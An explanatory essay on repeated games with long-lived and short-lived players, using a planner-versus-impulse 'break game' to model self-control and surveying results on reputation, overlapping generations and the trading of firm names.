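# Repeated games between long-lived and short-lived players as a model of transient drives

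## What are long-lived and short-lived players, and how could an impulse be one?

In a repeated game, players face the same decision many times and can base what they do now on what happened earlier. In many such games every player stays to the end, but in others only one does. This long-lived player takes part in every round and cares about later payoffs as well as current ones. The short-lived opponents each play one round, care only about that round's payoff, and are then replaced. The standard example is a shop whose customers each buy once. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, observe that people distrust a watch offered by a stranger on a subway platform but feel easier about a bargain from an established jeweller. Unlike the stranger, the jeweller has future customers to consider.

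Economists have also used the same structure to model self-control. A person who plans years ahead still has urges to rest, eat, smoke or spend, and many of these last only minutes. An urge, treated as a player, has no stake in what happens after it passes. In that respect it resembles a customer who will never come back, so theorems about shops and customers might apply to a person and her cravings.

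The two uses have separate histories. *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) traces the market model to Herbert Simon's 1951 discussion of employment and to two 1980 papers, one by Dybvig and Spatt and one by Shapiro, on manufacturers who keep up quality to protect their reputations. A formal theory of reputation followed from 1982 onwards. The divided self had entered economics earlier, when Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone free to revise a spending plan will stick to it. He found that she generally won't unless she discounts all future dates at one constant rate, and wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (published in final form in 1981), added a lasting planner to this series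 of selves. Fudenberg, who had worked on the general theory with Kreps and Maskin, brought the two together with Levine in 2006. Their paper, *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, models self-control as a game between one patient self and a sequence of short-run selves.

### The break game

The running example is a person who works at a desk and gets tired every so often. The planner, the part of her that weighs the whole future, either sets aside a proper break (H) or works straight through (L). The current impulse to rest either waits for the break (c) or takes a distracted rest at once (s), such as looking at her phone with the document still open. Both choose simultaneously in the game-theory sense, meaning that neither knows the other's choice when making its own.

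A stage game is one round of the repeated game. It consists of the players, their actions and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. In each cell below, the planner's payoff comes first and the impulse's second.

| | Impulse waits (c) | Impulse rests at once (s) |
|---|---|---|
| **Planner sets aside a break (H)** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
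| **Planner works through (L)** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is Mailath and Samuelson's product-choice game, including its numbers, with the labels changed. The letters come from their version, in which a firm chooses between high and low effort and a customer chooses between a customised and a standardised product.

One story that fits these payoffs is that if the impulse waits and the break comes, the impulse gets a real rest (3) and the planner gets a stretch of undivided attention but loses the time the break takes (2). If the impulse waits and no break comes, the impulse gets nothing (0) and the planner gets the attention without losing that time (3). If the impulse doesn't wait, it gets a distracted rest, which is worth more to it when a real break follows (2) than when none does (1). A distracted rest is bad for the planner, who gets 1 if there is no break and 0 if the planner also gives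 up time for one.

A best response is an action that gives a player the most, given what it expects the other player to do. The planner's best response is always to work through (L), which brings 3 rather than 2 if the impulse waits, and 1 rather than 0 if it rests at once. L is therefore strictly dominant, meaning that it does better than the alternatives whatever the other player does. The impulse has no strictly dominant action, because it does best by waiting if the break is coming (3 against 2) and by resting at once if it isn't (1 against 0). If the impulse assigns probability *p* to the break, waiting brings 3*p* on average and resting at once brings 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so waiting is at least as good exactly when *p* is one half or more.

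In a Nash equilibrium, neither player would gain by switching actions alone. The only one in this game is Ls, because L is dominant for the planner and s is the impulse's best response to L. A single round therefore ends at Ls, with a payoff of 1 for each player. Both would be better off at Hc, where the planner gets 2 and the impulse gets 3, but the planner could then get 3 by switching to L.

Only the planner is tempted to deviate, by working through the break. An impulse that expects the break already wants to wait, so no threat is needed. But the impulse needs a reason to expect the break, and in a single round a promise would not provide one, because a planner who intended to work through would have every reason to make the same promise.

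Suppose the planner could commit publicly before the impulse responds, say with a timer that locks the computer at three o'clock. If it commits to H, the impulse waits and the planner gets 2. If it commits to L, the impulse rests at once and the planner gets 1. The planner's Stackelberg payoff is therefore 2, which is the most it could secure by committing publicly to one action before the impulse responds. (Committing to a lottery could do better. If the planner had to set aside the break slightly more than half the time, the impulse would be just willing to wait, and the planner would get almost 2.5 on average.) The planner has no timer in the game as it stands, and a substitute for one would raise its payoff from 1 to roughly 2 in each round.

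Repetition might provide a substitute. Let the planner stay the same, let a new impulse arrive each time the person tires, and let later impulses see whether the planner set aside the earlier breaks. The planner now faces a stream of payoffs, and comparing streams requires some way of weighing later rounds against earlier ones. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, does this: it is the weight that a player gives to a payoff one round later. A payoff two rounds off gets the weight δ², and so on. If the planner receives $u_t$ in round *t*, counting from zero, its normalised payoff for the whole game is

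$$(1-\delta)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\delta^{t}u_t .$$

The factor 1 − δ only rescales the sum to match the table, so a steady 2 in every round is worth 2. A planner that takes 3 in the first round and 1 in every later round gets 3(1 − δ) + δ, or 3 − 2δ. That is 1.2 when δ = 0.9, less than a steady 2, but 2.6 when δ = 0.2, so the quick gain is then worth more. In this literature, a patient player is one with a δ near 1.

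Because δ is constant, the planner is the consistent person of Strotz's analysis, whose ranking of future dates does not change as they approach. If the planner goes back on a promised break, it does so because the impulse is already waiting and giving the break would now only lower its own payoff, not because the planner becomes impatient at the last minute.

### Short-lived, myopic and forgetful

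An impulse can be short-lived, short-sighted (it gives little weight to later payoffs) or forgetful (it registers little of earlier rounds), and it can have any one of these limits without the others.

Some of the confusion comes from game theory's vocabulary. Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, defines a short-lived player as one with a one-period horizon who therefore optimises myopically, so the definition settles both how long the player lives and how far ahead it cares. He adds that it is standard to "abuse language" by treating the whole string of such players as a single myopic one. This shortcut is harmless for customers who each buy once, but it can mislead when the players are drives.

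Some cravings are short-lived. Shefrin and Thaler describe a diner whose hunger, heightened by the smells from the kitchen, leads him to order more than he can eat, though he would order the right amount by telephone at three in the afternoon. That craving is gone by the end of the meal, but a smoker's craving for nicotine can persist for decades. If it only ever pulls towards the next cigarette, it is myopic, meaning that it gives no weight to later payoffs, but it will still be there tomorrow for the smoker to satisfy or resist.

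A short-lived player can also care about what happens after its life ends. A flash of worry about an exam may last a minute and be entirely about next month. Strotz describes a family in which brothers share an estate and the eldest divides each year's proceeds. Each year the eldest dies and the next takes over, yet every brother cares to some extent about the welfare of the rest. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2012), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria with Finite Social Memory*, point out that a player who lives forever can be replaced with a chain of short-lived players, each of whom values what its successor will receive, without changing the game. A short life therefore matters here only because, in the cases that interest economists, short-lived players also have short-term concerns.

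Long-lived and short-lived players are sometimes hard to tell apart, even in principle. In *Timing and Self-Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) study impulsive selves that last longer than one round. They give these selves the discount factor δμ, where δ is the planner's own discount factor and μ is at least 0 and less than 1. They say μ can represent either the probability that the present impulsive self survives into the next round or extra impatience in a single, permanent impulsive self. With δ = 0.95 and μ = 0.6, both kinds of self give the next round a weight of 0.57. They then influence the person in the same way, but only the permanent self is sure to be around later for the planner to reward or disappoint.

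In the standard models, short-lived players have at least some information about earlier play. Fudenberg and colleagues assume that everyone who acts in a given round has seen all the previous rounds, including players who act only once. Mailath and Samuelson let each short-lived player see signals of what the long-lived player has done but hide the choices of earlier short-lived players, and note that their argument also holds if those choices are visible. Tiredness would be a forgetful drive if it pressed just as hard after a month of reliable breaks as after a month of cancelled ones. People can be forgetful too. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) bases its theory of willpower on "the imperfect recall of past motives and feelings", which leaves a person to infer from her past actions how strong her will is.

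The impulses in the break game are short-lived and myopic, so no later reward or penalty can influence them. They do remember the planner's record, though, and can respond to it.

### What the analogy takes for granted

Treating an impulse as a player assumes that it has a payoff, expects something of the planner, and chooses accordingly. Words like "expects" are shorthand and don't require a little person inside the head. Fudenberg and Levine remark that their two selves can equally well be two subsystems whose interaction produces the behaviour of one self. The analogy does require some independence between the parts. Shefrin and Thaler took this idea from the political theorist Donald McIntosh, who thought self-control "paradoxical" unless the psyche contains more than one "energy system".

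Payoffs are the easiest of these to grant, since an urge can be more or less satisfied. In Fudenberg and Levine's 2006 model, the patient self wants its short-run selves to do well. It ranks the outcomes of the current round as the short-run self does, and the two differ only over the future. In the break game, the planner and the impulse disagree even about the current round, since the planner's best cell, Lc, is the impulse's worst. That makes sense if the planner has aims of its own, such as finishing a document, that don't include satisfying the impulse. The break game therefore assumes more conflict within a mind than is usual in the economics of self-control, and results from one kind of model may not hold in the other.

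Treating an impulse as having expectations is a stronger assumption. In the 2006 model, each short-run self sees the planner's action before it moves, so its expectations about the planner, as Fudenberg and Levine put it, "do not matter". In the break game, they determine what the impulse does, because it waits only if *p* is at least one half. For the game to fit tiredness, it would be enough if the urge to rest weakened when breaks had been coming reliably and strengthened when they had not, even if tiredness involves no belief about probabilities. Some urges may work this way. Others, such as the need for air, almost certainly don't, and the break game is the wrong model for those, however short-lived they are.

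Embrey (2019) notes in *A Review of Economic Dual-Self Modelling* that most dual-self models give the deliberating self complete knowledge of the other self's problem. He calls this assumption "clearly unrealistic", quoting Brocas and Carrillo. The break game relies on the same assumption, since the planner can see the whole table.

The model also has to define what counts as one round. A customer's visit has a beginning and an end, but the boundaries of an impulse are less clear. Fudenberg and Levine came to regard the fixed length of a round as a real defect in their earlier model, in which each short-run self lasted exactly one period. A commitment made one period before a temptation could be very valuable in that model, but the same commitment made within the period had no value, whether a period was a day or a second. In the break game, one bout of tiredness counts as one round, which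 becomes ambiguous if the bout fades and comes back twice within the hour. It could then be three impulses or one impulse that plays three times, and those are different games.

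## Why can the future not discipline a player who will not see it?

A threat can influence a player only if that player will still be there, and still care, when the penalty arrives. A short-lived player is gone by the next round, so no one can influence it with threats or promises about later rounds. Fudenberg and colleagues begin their 1990 paper by showing how much this matters in a prisoner's dilemma whose outcome depends on who moves first.

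In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or cheats. In this example, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 3 and the other gets 0. A long-lived player plays this game against a new short-lived opponent in every round, and everyone can see what happened in all earlier rounds.

If both players choose at the same time, the short-lived player cheats whatever has happened before, because cheating earns it 3 rather than 2 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a cheat. Between two long-lived players, the threat of later retaliation could outweigh that gain of 1, but here the retaliation would hit a later short-lived player instead. The long-lived player therefore has no reason to cooperate, since cooperating would earn it 0 instead of 1 now and could not make later opponents cooperate. Each player gets 1 in every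 round, however patient the long-lived player is.

The short-lived player would still defect if it saw the long-lived player's move before choosing its own. Defecting earns it 3 rather than 2 if the long-lived player cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the long-lived player defects, so it would exploit a long-lived player that cooperated first.

If the short-lived player moves first, the long-lived player can follow a rule of copying that move. Under this rule, the short-lived player gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by cheating, so it cooperates. The reply comes within the same encounter, while the short-lived player is still there to benefit or suffer from it.

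This only works if the long-lived player is willing to follow the rule. It will readily cheat a cheat, since that yields 1 rather than 0, but cooperating with a cooperator means accepting 2 when it could get 3. Later opponents will have seen any betrayal, and if they respond by cheating from then on, the betrayer gets 3 once and 1 in every round afterwards. That stream is worth 3 − 2δ, which is no better than a steady 2 as long as δ is at least one half. The immediate reply therefore keeps the short-lived player honest only because the long-lived player has a stake in later rounds. Without that stake, the long-lived player would cheat after any opening move, and its opponent, expecting this, would open by cheating.

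If impulses are short-lived players, the same limit applies to them. In this model, an impulse responds only to what it expects to happen before it passes. Suppose someone vows that if she picks up her phone now, she will run an extra five kilometres on Saturday. The vow does not deter the impulse, because by Saturday it will be gone and the planner will do the running. A program that turns the screen grey as soon as she opens the app can deter it, because the grey screen spoils the distracted rest while the impulse is still there to enjoy it.

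### The best-response constraint

To generalize the example, Fudenberg and colleagues define a set B of all the combinations of actions for a single round in which each short-lived player's action is a best response to the others' actions. A player may also choose randomly, for example by tossing a coin between two actions, and its opponent then responds to the odds. With one short-lived player, B is that player's best-response curve. In the simultaneous prisoner's dilemma, B contains only combinations in which the short-lived player cheats.

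For the break game, let *p* again be the probability that the planner sets aside the break, and let *q* be the probability that the impulse waits for it. Because the impulse's choice turns on whether *p* reaches one half, B consists of three pieces:

- *p* < ½ and *q* = 0
- *p* = ½ and any *q* from 0 to 1
- *p* > ½ and *q* = 1

The planner's average payoff in a round has a simple form. An impulse that waits is worth 2 more to the planner than one that doesn't, whether or not there is a break (2 against 0, or 3 against 1). Setting aside the break costs the planner 1, whatever the impulse does. Starting from the payoff of 1 at Ls, this gives

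$$g_1(p,q) = 1 + 2q - p .$$

Without constraints, the planner would do best at *q* = 1 and *p* = 0, where an impulse waits for a break but never gets one, and the planner gets 3. That point is not in B, where the planner's highest payoff is 2.5, at *p* = ½ and *q* = 1.

By Proposition 1 of the paper, no equilibrium can give the long-lived player a payoff outside the range that B allows. In equilibrium, a short-lived player correctly anticipates how the others will play, including any randomising, and chooses whatever gives it the most in the current round, because it cares about nothing else. The play in every round therefore lies in B. The long-lived player's payoff for the whole game is a weighted average of its payoffs in each round, with weights (1 − δ)δ<sup>t</sup> that add up to 1, so it cannot exceed the highest payoff that B allows. In the break game, this means the planner can never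 get more than 2.5.

The second half of the proposition gives a floor. In each round the long-lived player can choose its own best response to what its opponent is about to do, so it always gets at least

$$\underline{v}=\min_{\alpha\in B}\;\max_{a_1}\; g_1(a_1,\alpha_2),$$

where α is a combination of actions in B, α₂ is the short-lived player's part of it and *a*₁ is the long-lived player's reply. In words, the short-lived player does whatever is worst for the long-lived player, among the things it could have some reason to do, and the long-lived player then makes the best of it. In the break game the worst is an impulse that rests at once. The planner's best reply is to work through, so its floor is 1.

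Neither half of the argument depends on δ. A more patient planner faces the same constraint, because the constraint comes from the other player's indifference to the future. For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether that player really leaves. Manea's lecture slides *Reputation* (2016) describe the short-lived player as either a series of one-period players or a single very impatient one. The proof covers both, although a drive that returns raises further questions.

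How much the constraint hurts the planner depends on the impulse's payoffs. In the break game, an impulse that trusts the planner prefers to wait, so Hc, where the break comes and the impulse waits for it, is in B. If a distracted rest followed by a real break were worth 4 to the impulse instead of 2, because two rests are better than one, resting at once would beat waiting whether the break was coming (4 against 3) or not (1 against 0). B would then contain only the combinations in which the impulse rests at once, and the only equilibrium would be Ls in every round, with a payoff of 1 for the planner. Even a perfect record of giving promised breaks would not help. To get the impulse to wait, the planner would have to change the round itself, for example by replying before the impulse has passed.

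### Holding the planner to the break

With the original payoffs, the planner needs discipline and the impulse does not, because only the planner can gain by breaking its word. Since the planner is long-lived, future payoffs can discipline it.

In what game theorists call a grim trigger, one lapse ends cooperation for good. Each round, the planner reserves a break and the impulse waits for it, until some break fails to appear. From then on, the planner always works through and every impulse rests at once.

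Each impulse does what is best for itself, waiting if it expects the break and resting at once if it doesn't. After one impulse has waited in vain, later ones rest at once because they no longer believe the break will come, not to retaliate on its behalf, and they lose nothing by doing so.

The planner compares a steady 2 with one round of 3 followed by 1 forever, the same calculation the long-lived player faced in the prisoner's dilemma. Keeping its word is at least as good as lapsing when δ is one half or more. After a lapse, the planner has no reason to resume the breaks, because the impulses would ignore them and it would get 0 instead of 1. Both sides therefore want to follow the pattern at every stage, including those reached only after a lapse. Equilibria with this property are called subgame perfect.

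If nobody randomises, play in each period must be Hc or Ls, the only two cells of the table that lie in B. An impulse that knows what is coming never waits for a break that won't appear (Lc) and never rests early when one will (Hs). The planner's payoff for the whole game is therefore an average of 2s and 1s. Mailath points out, for the firm in the original version of the game, that every payoff from 1 to 2 is possible in some equilibrium once δ reaches one half. For example, a long spell of distrust followed by permanent trust could give a payoff of 1.5.

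That range is wide, and its bottom end remains an equilibrium however patient the planner is, because if every impulse expects the planner to work through, the planner may as well do so. A good record doesn't change this by itself. Mailath and Samuelson observe that the game remaining after any history is identical to the original game, so under the standard theory, customers have no reason to think the firm is more likely to make the effort now than at the start, however often it has done so. Fudenberg and colleagues also decline to pick a solution, though they suggest that with a single long-lived player, a natural candidate is the equilibrium that player likes best.

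### The cost of a hidden coin toss

The best payoff in B was 2.5, but equilibrium payoffs go no higher than 2. This gap is the paper's main discovery, and it comes from what players can see of each other's randomising.

To get 2.5, the planner has to set aside the break exactly half the time, at random, with the impulse always waiting. Suppose it decides by a public coin toss, so later impulses can check whether it obeyed the result. If it ever disobeys, later impulses never trust it again. When the coin indicates no break, the planner is happy to comply. When the coin indicates a break, complying brings 2 now and an average of 2.5 afterwards, while disobeying brings 3 now and 1 afterwards. Complying is at least as good when δ is 0.4 or more, so a reasonably patient planner can get 2.5. This is a case of Proposition 2, which says that if everyone can observe the randomising, a sufficiently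 patient long-lived player can get any payoff that B allows above its floor.

A planner's reasons for skipping a break are usually harder for others to observe than a public coin flip. Later impulses may know that Tuesday's break didn't happen without knowing whether the planner skipped it because of the coin or by choice. The planner can then skip any break and blame the coin. It would prefer to do this every time, because its payoff is 3 from skipping and 2 from taking the break.

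For the planner to go on choosing at random, it must be indifferent between its two actions. The extra 1 that it gains by skipping must therefore cost it exactly as much later on. This requirement is enough to prove that no equilibrium gives it more than 2. Let *M* be the most the planner can get in any equilibrium, and look at the first round. If the planner is certain to work through, the impulse rests at once and the planner gets only 1 in that round. Otherwise it sets aside the break with some probability, and then setting it aside must be at least as good for the planner as anything else it could do. Its payoff for the whole game therefore equals what it gets by setting the break aside: at most 2 now and at most *M* from the next round on, since what remains is the same game again. So

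$$M \le (1-\delta)\,2 + \delta M ,$$

which simplifies to *M* ≤ 2 for every δ below 1.

Proposition 3 gives the same cap in general form. No equilibrium pays the long-lived player more than

$$v^{*}=\max_{\alpha\in B}\;\min_{a_1\in\,\mathrm{supp}(\alpha_1)} g_1(a_1,\alpha_2),$$

where supp(α₁) is the set of actions that the long-lived player uses with some probability. When it randomises, the formula counts only the worst of these actions. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Equilibrium Payoffs with Long-Run and Short-Run Players and Imperfect Public Information*, explain *v*\* as the most that a player can get if others cannot trust it to refrain from picking its favourite among the actions it is supposed to mix. Proposition 4 completes the picture for a single long-lived player: if it is patient enough, every payoff from the floor up to *v*\* is possible. In the break game that means from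 1 to 2, the same range as without randomising. Fudenberg and Levine work out which payoffs are possible for patient players when several of them are long-lived.

In an equilibrium where the planner does randomise, the risk of losing trust cancels the extra half point. Suppose δ is 0.9, the planner sets aside the break half the time, and the impulse waits. After each skipped break, a public lottery ends all trust with probability 1/9. After a break that takes place, trust continues. While trust lasts, the planner averages 2.5 a round, but each skipped break risks a permanent fall from 2 to 1, which exactly offsets the gain from skipping. The planner's payoff for the whole game is therefore 2, the same as if it had always set aside the break. Trust is certain to break down eventually, after eighteen rounds on average, even though the planner keeps to the arrangement throughout. The impulses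 also lose, because one that waits for an even chance of a break gets 1.5 on average, half of what it would get from a reliable planner.

Fudenberg and colleagues also construct equilibria without the lottery, in which the short-lived players keep a running account of the long-lived player's payoffs against a target and withdraw their trust whenever it gets too far ahead. With a target of 2 and δ = 0.9, if a planner skips a break and takes 3, the next impulse rests at once, which gives the planner 1 and brings the account roughly level. The impulse after that waits again. Because the 3 comes before the 1, a planner that keeps skipping stays slightly ahead, so a second round of distrust is sometimes needed. This is more forgiving than a grim trigger and perhaps a more plausible picture of how a tired person's trust in her own plans rises and falls, but it requires the impulses to have access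 to something like a running total.

In the break game the planner can do without randomising, because a certain break gets the impulse to wait just as an even chance does. The paper's own example is harsher. The long-lived player chooses a row, the short-lived player chooses a column, and the long-lived player's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 | −1, −100 |
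| **Down** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |

The long-lived player wants its opponent to choose Left. If the opponent is sure of Up, it chooses Middle, and if it is sure of Down, it chooses Right. Either way the long-lived player gets 0. Left is a best response only when the probability of Down is between 1/2 and 100/101, so the long-lived player has to randomize between Up and Down. If its randomization were observable, it could play each action half the time and average 3, halfway between its payoffs of 4 and 2 when the opponent chooses Left. When opponents can see its actions but not the odds it uses, it can get no more than 2, its payoff from the less attractive of the two actions.

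Being more patient doesn't shrink the gap. A planner in the break game with δ = 0.999 still gets at most 2. The gap closes completely if the long-lived player judges a stream of payoffs by its long-run average instead of discounting (Proposition 5). Under discounting, every round has some weight, so any gain from skipping a break has to be offset later. A single round doesn't change an average over infinitely many rounds, so the planner doesn't mind how any particular toss comes out and stays indifferent without anyone punishing a skipped break.

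The planner must still be kept from skipping too many breaks over the long run, and a running account can do that. Impulses wait as long as the planner's total is no more than 2.5 per round played so far, and rest at once when it is higher. If the planner skips every break it can, its average rises above 2.5 and the impulses rest at once until it falls back, so the planner gains nothing overall. A planner that tosses a fair coin will also exceed 2.5 from time to time, typically infinitely often, but by the law of large numbers its average settles at 2.5 and the share of rounds in which impulses rest at once shrinks towards zero.

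Nobody is infinitely patient, so for a real planner whose motives are fully known the relevant ceiling is 2. (Fudenberg and colleagues note that the ceiling can rise if the short-lived players have even slight doubts about those motives, which is where reputation comes in.)

### If both players lasted

The standard result for long-lived players is the folk theorem. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a version for players who discount the future and whose equilibria must be subgame perfect. For any pair of average payoffs that two players could jointly produce, and that gives each more than the minimum to which the other could hold it, some equilibrium yields exactly those payoffs if both players are patient enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such players can sustain cooperation in all three orders of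 play. When they move simultaneously, the payoffs used above require a δ of at least one half.

Their proof relies on mutual punishment. After any deviation, both players hold each other to low payoffs for a fixed number of rounds, then return to the original plan. Deviating during the punishment restarts it. Punishing may hurt the punisher, but each player accepts this because refusing would delay the return to better payoffs. A short-lived player has no such reason to accept a loss. In another example from the 1990 paper, the short-lived player has an action that would hold the long-lived player to −2, but that action is worse for the short-lived player than its alternatives, whatever the long-lived player does. A long-lived opponent could threaten to use it anyway, but a short-lived one never will, so the long-lived player's floor rises from −2 to 0. The best-response constraint can therefore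 protect a long-lived player as well as limit it.

In the break game, being short-lived protects the impulse. Suppose the planner schedules a break in two rounds out of every five, in a fixed rotation that everyone knows. Short-lived impulses would wait in the two rounds with a break and rest at once in the other three, giving the planner an average of 1.4. A single lasting, patient impulse might wait in all five rounds if the planner would otherwise end the breaks and leave it with a payoff of 1 for ever. By waiting, it would get 3 twice and 0 three times, an average of about 1.2. The planner would then average about 2.6, more than it could get from short-lived impulses even by tossing a coin in public. Because the lasting impulse cares about future payoffs, the threat of losing later breaks can make it wait even in rounds when it knows no break is coming.

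## What changes if the short-lived player lasts longer or comes back?

Someone who gets hungry at noon today and again at noon tomorrow may have two impulses or one that comes back. Physiology doesn't determine which. In the theory, it depends on whether the payoff for today's hunger gives any weight to tomorrow's. If it does, the two are a single player, and the planner can influence it today with promises and threats about tomorrow. Otherwise, the planner in effect faces two separate players, and those promises and threats don't influence the first.

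### A drive that comes back

Suppose a drive meets the planner every *k* rounds and discounts each round by the same δ as the planner. Its next encounter then has the weight δ<sup>k</sup>. In the simultaneous prisoner's dilemma, with its payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, let the planner cooperate with the drive until it cheats and then cheat it at every later encounter. The drive then faces the same choice as the long-lived player did earlier, with δ<sup>k</sup> in place of δ, so it cooperates when

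$$\delta^{k}\ge \tfrac12 .$$

The largest possible *k* is 68 at δ = 0.99 and 6 at δ = 0.9, because the drive has to return before a later payoff has lost half its weight, which takes about 69 and 6.6 rounds respectively. Dividing time into shorter rounds makes no difference. If each round is split in half, *k* doubles, but the discount factor for each half-round is √δ, so the weight on the next encounter stays the same.

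The planner must also want to keep its side of the bargain. If several drives take turns and each sees how the planner treats the others, a planner that betrays one drive loses everyone's cooperation from the next round on, and a δ of ½ is enough to deter betrayal. If each drive sees only its own encounters with the planner, the planner faces the same condition as the drive, δ<sup>k</sup> ≥ ½.

A lasting impulse needs more patience to wait through longer stretches without a break. In the break game's five-round rotation, the order is break, no break, break, no break, no break. An impulse that waits every time is most tempted to give up at the start of the two consecutive encounters without a break. If it keeps waiting, it gets 0, 0, 3, 0, 3, and the cycle repeats. If it rests at once, it gets 1 now and 1 in every later encounter, because the planner stops giving breaks. Waiting is better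 only if the impulse values its next encounter at least about 0.85 times as much as the current one. With a per-round discount factor of δ = 0.99, it could return as seldom as every 16 rounds and still be willing to wait, but at δ = 0.9 it would have to return every round.

Hunger and sleepiness return often enough to meet these conditions if they are moderately patient, but it is much less clear that they have any patience. The smoker's craving may return every hour, but it is myopic, so no value of *k* is small enough. Behaviour alone is a poor guide to whether a drive is patient. If a person skips a snack to protect tomorrow's dinner, her hunger may be looking ahead, or a planner may be overruling a short-sighted hunger. An urge may also weaken because giving in to it made her ill last week, which requires memory but no concern for the future.

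### Lives that overlap

A player that lasts for several rounds and then leaves for good can still have reason to cooperate for most of its life. This happens in overlapping-generations games, in which new players arrive while some old ones are still present. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, used such games to explain why people with finite careers cooperate in organisations that outlast them.

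In a simple example, each player in the prisoner's dilemma lives for two rounds, the first with an older partner and the second with a younger one. The old player always cheats because it has no later round to lose. Suppose each young player cooperates as long as every young player before it has. It then gets 0 while young and 3 when old. If it cheats while young, it gets 1 in each round, because the next young player will cheat too. Cooperating is at least as good when 3δ ≥ 1 + δ, which again means a δ of at least one half. The reward for cooperating while young is the chance to cheat a cooperative partner when old.

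The last round matters less when players live longer. Suppose each player lives for ten rounds, five with an older partner and five with a younger one, and cooperates in all but its own final round. It then has eight rounds of mutual cooperation, one in which its older partner cheats it, and one in which it cheats its younger partner. Without discounting, its lifetime payoff is 19, or 1.9 a round, compared with 1.5 a round when players live for two rounds. A player that cheats one round early gains 1 in that round but loses 2 in its last, because its partner no longer cooperates.

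Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved that players can approximately sustain any mutually beneficial outcome in any stage game if their lives and overlaps are long enough. Smith (1992), in *Folk theorems in overlapping generations games*, proved several stronger versions of this result.

Overlap can even allow payoffs that two permanent players with equal patience could not reach. *A New Folk Theorem in OLG Games* (Morooka, 2022) starts from the fact that young and old players who discount the future value the present round differently, so they can trade favours across time. In the dilemma above, Morooka's theorem lets every generation average nearly 2.5 over its life, although no single round can give both players more than 2. Each player does well while young and worse later, in rounds that matter little from the standpoint of its first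 round. Just before it leaves, its partners give it a "terminal bonus", several rounds of its best payoff, so that it doesn't break the arrangement near the end. This requires very long lives, and longer still as δ approaches 1. Cremer found that an organisation may do better with the opposite arrangement, in which the youngest workers get the hardest tasks.

All of this depends on there being no known last generation. Rasmusen (2006), in *Answers to Odd-Numbered Problems, 4th Edition of Games and Information*, describes a case where each person lives for two periods and is born with one unit of chocolate that won't keep. The young can give half of theirs to the old, who would otherwise go hungry. If everyone knows which generation is the last, its young will give nothing. The generation before then has no reason to give either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first generation,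 so no one gives. An uncertain end does much less damage. The gifts survive even if the chance that barbarians steal all the chocolate at the end of each period is as high as two-thirds.

The threat behind the gifts is more doubtful. In Rasmusen's equilibrium, one refusal ends them forever. Prescott and Ríos-Rull (2000), in *On the Equilibrium Concept for Overlapping Generations Organizations*, argue that if beliefs are rational, any later generation in the same situation as the first must do as well as the first did. On that view, a refusal could hardly end the gifts permanently, since the next young person could start them again. A milder rule, under which each young person gives except to an old person who refused without cause, might survive this objection. *Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment* (2001) also provides some evidence that people don't find these equilibria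 easily, since its subjects failed to exploit the game's structure over time.

Cravings that last a few minutes rarely overlap with their successors, so they can rarely cooperate this way. Longer-lived interests fit better. Someone's interest in learning Italian might last a year and overlap for a few months with a new interest in the piano. The piano interest could give up some evenings so that she can finish the Italian course, and later benefit when a third interest does the same for it. To count as cooperation, this would require the piano interest to give weight to its own last months and keep track of how earlier interests behaved. *Organizations and Overlapping Generations Games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 2001) studies newcomers who did not witness what happened before they joined. A new interest would be in the same position if it had no access to the person's memory. But a planner that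 dislikes unfinished courses would produce the same behaviour, so a habit of finishing things is weak evidence for the model.

### A name that someone will buy

A player that leaves after one round may still protect its reputation if it can sell that reputation. Kreps (2011), in *Corporate culture and economic theory*, a chapter first published in 1990, separated the firm that customers trust from the people who own it. The study notes *Kreps (1990)* (2010) describe how a short-lived seller buys a name, trades under it, and resells it for the same price unless he has abused it, which makes it worthless.

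In the original shop version of the break game, an owner with a trusted name gets 2 by making the effort and 3 by cheating the customer, while an owner without one gets 1. Suppose each owner pays *p* for the name at the start of a round and an honest owner sells it for *p* at the end, when money is worth δ times what it was at the start. An honest owner then gets 2 − *p* + δ*p*, and a cheat gets 3 − *p*. Honesty is at least as good as cheating if δ*p* ≥ 1, and the name is worth buying if (1 − δ)*p* ≤ 1. Both conditions can hold only if δ is at least one half, the same threshold that applies to an owner who stays for ever. At δ = 0.9, any price between about 1.1 and 10 satisfies both. The sale price gives the owner a reason to consider rounds after he leaves. But if customers ignore the name, nobody will pay for it, and every owner cheats.

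In Kreps's version the problem is effort. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, instead studies owners who differ in quality. If customers can't see when a firm changes hands, there is always an active market for names, but there is no equilibrium in which only good owners buy the good names. Tadelis (2002), in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, adds effort and finds that old owners have as much incentive to work as young ones. According to the summary of an earlier working-paper version, the market can collapse if changes of ownership become public. In *Observable Reputation Trading*, however, good new owners buy from good old owners and keep the most valuable customers, even though those customers can see that the firm has changed hands.

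When owners overlap, the older ones can sell the firm to their younger colleagues. *Something to Prove* (Bar-Isaac 2004) describes people who work for their own reputation when young and, because they hope to make such a sale, for the firm's when old. But in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation*, Marvel and Ye (2008) model a market for names that leaves all firms worse off if they discount the future. Successful firms earn a smaller premium for good performance while they are active, because they collect the full value of their reputation only when they sell it.

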